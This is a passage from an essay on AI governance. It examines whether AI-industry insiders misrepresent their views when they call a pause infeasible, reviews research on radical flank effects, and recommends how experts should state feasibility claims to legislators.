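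If they are right, many insiders are waiting for one another, as in the threshold model. Some insiders were surprised by how many colleagues had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which is consistent with this. But nobody has surveyed these insiders' private views. One reader of the post asked whether most of them really wanted a stop, and worried that people would start treating genuine disagreement as secret dishonesty.

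Another reader objected to the word "lying", arguing that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. That seems right, and it narrows the dispute. An insider can honestly work for a modest measure, but when they call a stronger one infeasible, they shouldn't let listeners think they don't want it.

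A comment on the post describes a harder case, from a Senate hearing in May 2023. Richard Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then turned to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, remarked that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". That was true, but the senators learned much less from it than from his earlier statement.

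In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues against campaigning for a pause. The essay appeared in 2026, soon after Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centers. Leicht accepts that a halt is "not strictly speaking impossible", because advanced AI depends on huge data centers that a government could shut down. Leicht's objection is mostly political. Proposals backed by the populist left and the populist right seldom become law, and moderate politicians can easily show they are not against technology by condemning the pause.

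Leicht also thinks that safety advocates would lose control of the details. Their allies care more about jobs or the power of big companies, and would want a victory before the next election. These allies would probably pass a moratorium within the United States and leave the international treaty for later, although a pause would need the treaty to work.

Later events partly support this. In November, Amodei rejected a pause and proposed speed limits instead, which is the kind of distancing Leicht expected. But Leicht also wrote that there were no friendly moderates in a position to benefit from the pause movement. By September there were plenty, including state legislators and the heads of several labs, though it is unclear whether the demand for a pause had helped them.

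Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* criticizes people for using the idea of the window to justify nonsensical proposals. That criticism is fair when insiders exaggerate what they want in order to shift the debate, but it doesn't apply to those who want a pause and can defend it.

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that the worry about respectability is misplaced, because most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Alfour started a campaign to tell them about both directly, although many experts had advised against it. As the campaign's founder, Alfour has a stake in thinking it was a good idea.

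### Dismissed before anyone looked

People who keep quiet about a pause because they think it is infeasible are assuming that someone has checked. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published three months before the first open letter calling for a pause, argued that people worried about AI mostly had not. Some had spent a decade and a half trying to design a superhuman AI of perfect goodness, yet thought that persuading people not to build a dangerous one was too ambitious. Grace had no strong view on whether to slow AI down, but thought the first guess should be "probably" and that people should think a good deal before ruling it out.

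Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Geneticists organized a moratorium on some of their own early experiments. Countries have barely pursued genetic modification of people, even though it might make those countries more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it.

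These cases show that people do sometimes hold back useful technologies. They are weaker evidence about AI, because most of them involved much less money and no race for military advantage. Grace's other point, that people often treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all, applies more easily to AI. Even if nobody can stop AI permanently, people might still be able to slow it for two years.

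Listeners should also be wary when the people predicting that AI companies will not reach an agreement are the ones who could make it. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all warned that AI could be a grave danger to humanity, yet they have continued to race. If the four decided to stop together, they could probably persuade many of the other people whose cooperation they needed, and few private citizens are better placed to get the Chinese government to listen.

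Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have limited power, because they depend on backers who expect progress and because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree to. Their broad agreement in September had not produced a binding limit by early December, so the obstacles are evidently real. Still, an executive who says the labs can't agree should be able to say whom they asked and what the answer was.

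### Do radical demands hurt moderates?

Researchers have tested how a radical group affects moderate groups with the same cause, which they call the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, and negative if the public blames them for what the radicals do.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate. Participants read about one group and then about a moderate group, whose description never changed. The researchers randomly varied the first group's tactics and, separately, its goals. In the climate experiment, its activists either held peaceful marches or damaged property and threw stones at cars. They wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil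 fuel use within one year.

In the climate experiment, radical tactics increased support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. Radical goals had no significant effect on that support in either experiment, and the difference in the climate experiment was about half a point.

An insider who calls for a pause is stating a radical goal, not using a radical tactic. These results suggest that the call would neither help nor harm people who ask for less, but it could harm the speaker. In the animal rights experiment, support for a group averaged 4.5 on a 7-point scale when its goals were moderate, but 2.5 when it wanted to end all human use of animals for food. An insider who calls for an AI pause would probably lose less support, since most Americans say they support one too.

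Studies of real and imagined protests have produced mixed results. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* describes a survey of 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, spent a week in November 2022 blocking the motorway around London. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The estimated effect is tiny, because awareness rose by only 0.21 points on average and each point was associated with 0.09 points more support. The protest would therefore account for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in support. A UN climate summit in the same weeks could explain much of the rest. The survey also had no randomly chosen comparison group, so even the 0.02 may not be an effect of the protest.

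A preregistered French experiment with 8,001 people, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit to moderates from extreme protests. It also found that the more extreme the protest people were shown, the less they supported climate policies. By contrast, Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies by Nylund and colleagues in which extreme protests alienated people from the activists but not from their cause. Joly likewise found that people disliked obstructive protests, but that these protests did not significantly change support for the activists' goals.

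| Study | People | Effect on support for moderates | Effect on support for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | +0.24 on a 7-point scale | None found |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | +3.8 on a 100-point scale | None found |
| Social Change Lab, not randomized | 1,415 | Slightly positive | None found |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 | None found | Negative |

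One reason for the disagreement may be that Simpson and colleagues described the two groups one right after the other, which they acknowledge makes a favorable contrast more likely. Experiments in which people compared policies instead of groups also found that an extreme proposal can make the moderate one on the same side look more centrist and increase its support. So a radical goal may help moderates when listeners see both proposals together.

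The effect might also work in reverse. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* suggests that people can make a sensible proposal look radical by inventing a milder one. Leahy and Gabe make much the same complaint about scaling policies. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a ban received weak support when set against safety rules. That result is consistent with this idea, but respondents may have preferred the rules without thinking the ban unreasonable.

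None of these studies tested legislators or the effect of an expert calmly stating a preference, so they can't settle Leicht's argument about how politicians behave. But they give insiders little reason to fear that admitting they want a pause would turn the public against smaller measures.

### What to say, and what it costs

An insider who backs a modest measure should also say what they would want if others agreed. One sentence is enough, such as "I would prefer a pause, but I am asking for mandatory tests because I think they can pass." Otherwise, people may misjudge what insiders think, as Czech adults did with their doctors. An experiment that corrected that mistake changed some people's behavior, which supports this advice, though the evidence comes from medicine. The risk is mostly to the speaker, who may lose influence or annoy an employer.

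Insiders should put technical and political claims in separate sentences. Engineers can test the claim "Inspectors could not find a hidden data center", but a member of Congress may be the better judge of "Congress would never pay for the inspectors". In 1958 the scientists in Geneva bargained their way to a threshold and then presented it as part of a technical finding, which made it harder to see what the later data had disproved. This advice is based on argument and cases like that one, not on experiments. Insiders who follow it give up some authority, because they have to admit that they have no special knowledge of the politics.

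Insiders should also say what would change their judgment of feasibility. DuPont's 1986 statement of what substitutes would require was far more useful to regulators than its earlier claim that restrictions were impractical. But a condition can become an excuse, as when a company offers to slow down only if every rival does. Insiders should therefore state conditions that outsiders can check and that someone could bring about. This recommendation is based on the threshold model and a small amount of historical evidence.

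Adding a probability and a date makes a judgment easier to use and to check. "Unrealistic" could mean a 2% chance or a 30% chance, either this year or ever. If Amodei had attached numbers to "untenable" in January, readers in September could have seen how far his view of feasibility had moved. But numbers can look more exact than they are, and journalists may quote them without the conditions. Politicians, like the Brazilian officials, may also give too little weight to how much evidence supports the numbers. This advice itself also rests mainly on argument rather than evidence.

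Disclosing a stake should help listeners decide how much to discount a claim. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by someone who runs a think tank, does this in its opening lines. The writer admits to having "skin in this game", because the think tank does the kind of work the post recommends, and tells readers to "discount accordingly". Executives should disclose what they stand to gain as well as what they stand to lose. The arithmetic of biased advice supports disclosure, but the evidence that ordinary listeners use it well is poor, as the experiment with car makers suggested. Speakers who disclose a stake may also be believed less when their claim is true.

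When insiders say what the public will accept, they should cite a poll instead of guessing. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. A legislator who heard only that California had dropped its shutdown requirement might have guessed that voters did not care. This advice has the most experimental support, but the German survey and the climate webinar suggest that poll figures have little effect on their own. They worked better in Fang and Innocenti's experiment, which combined them with an explanation of the policy. Insiders should also give the wording of the question and say who paid for the poll, although this takes time and may weaken the point.

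Insiders who change their minds should say so as prominently as they stated the original judgment, and explain whether the facts, the risks or other people's intentions changed. Otherwise, people will go on repeating the old judgment and may misread the new one. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* mentions that in 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. This is compatible with Amodei's rejection of a pause in November if Anthropic wants the option to exist but does not want anyone to use it now, which it could have said in one sentence. People probably avoid public reversals because opponents will call them inconsistent. No experiment discussed here tested such reversals.

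### Rewriting "a slowdown is impossible"

Suppose the head of an AI company is about to tell a Senate committee that a slowdown is impossible. A more useful answer might be the following, in which all the numbers are invented:

"I would support a two-year limit on how fast companies develop the most advanced AI if every leading American and Chinese developer accepted it. I think inspectors could detect large violations, but nobody has tried this at full scale. I put the chance that Congress passes such a limit by the end of 2028 at 20%. It would be 60% if China agreed to inspections first, and 10% if it did not. My company would lose revenue, though it might keep its lead. I would lower these estimates if a trial inspection failed."

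| What the executive adds | What a senator learns |
|---|---|
| "I would support a two-year limit" | The executive is not against the measure, and means a temporary limit rather than a permanent stop |
| "if every leading American and Chinese developer accepted it" | A law that binds only one company, or one country, would not have the executive's support |
| "inspectors could detect large violations, but nobody has tried" | The technical obstacle is a lack of testing, which Congress could pay for |
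| "20%" and "by the end of 2028" | The limit is unlikely but not hopeless, and there is a date for checking the forecast |
| "60% if China agreed", "10% if it did not" | Most of the doubt is about China |
| "lose revenue, though it might keep its lead" | The executive has a stake on both sides |
| "if a trial inspection failed" | There is a test that would change the executive's mind |

The senator can also work out that the executive's estimates imply a 20% chance that China agrees, by solving 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.2, where q is that chance. If diplomats could raise it to 50%, the chance of a limit would rise from 20% to 35%. This assumes that an agreement would itself make Congress more willing to act. If the executive thinks that only a disaster would persuade China to agree, the disaster might also be what persuades Congress, and diplomacy would then raise the chance of a limit by less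 than 15 points. The senator should ask the executive whether an agreement reached without a disaster would make Congress more willing to act.

The longer answer is harder to fit into a headline, and a hostile senator could quote only the 20%. But the committee would have learned nothing from "a slowdown is impossible" about inspections or China, the two things it could do something about.

### When the answer is still no

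When a measure won't work, insiders should say so, without adding conditions just to sound open-minded. Suppose a senator asks whether the United States could permanently prevent anyone from building superhuman AI by pausing its own companies. An insider should say no. As Leicht argues, the chips, money and skilled people would eventually gather somewhere else, and one country outside the agreement would be enough to host them. Export controls on chips could delay this, but supply chains would move over time and other countries already have some of the hardware.

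The insider should be just as exact about which proposal the "no" applies to. The temporary American pause that Lifland favors has a different purpose, to start negotiations, and might achieve it.

When an insider thinks a policy isn't feasible, "possible if every country agrees and nobody ever cheats" is a poor substitute for "no." The insider doesn't expect the condition to hold, and a busy legislator might take the answer as encouragement.

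### Objections

Some people think forecasters should ignore the effects of what they say. A forecaster who worries about discouraging campaigners will be tempted to slightly raise their estimate of a policy's chances, and once listeners suspect this, they can't trust any of the forecaster's estimates. Forecasters also seldom know how much influence they have.

This is a good reason never to change a probability for effect, but insiders should still state the conditions, because an unconditional forecast can help make itself true. The executive in the example avoids this problem by reporting beliefs about both cases without distorting either. Most insiders have so little influence that they can safely give a single number, but the head of a leading lab or a minister's adviser can't assume it is safe.

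Optimism can also mislead people. Suppose an advocacy group has time to work on only one of two bills. Passing the strong bill would be worth 100 to the group, and passing the weak bill would be worth 30. The weak bill has a 60% chance of passing, so working on it is worth 18 on average.

| True chance of the strong bill | What the insider says | Bill the group works on | Average loss from the mistake |
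|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | Strong | 8 |
| 25% | 10% | Weak | 7 |

In the first case the group gives up 18 for a bill really worth 10, and in the second it gives up 25 for one worth 18. The losses are about equal, so insiders have no general reason to lean toward optimism or caution. In practice, optimism can do other damage. A legislator who believes the labs are about to slow down voluntarily may see no need for a law, and hopeful articles about AI safety seemed to weaken support for a pause.

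Excessive pessimism is harder to discover because the group never tries the strong bill. Insiders who call a measure infeasible should therefore revisit that judgment on the date they named and check whether anyone had tried the measure or people had just taken their word for it.
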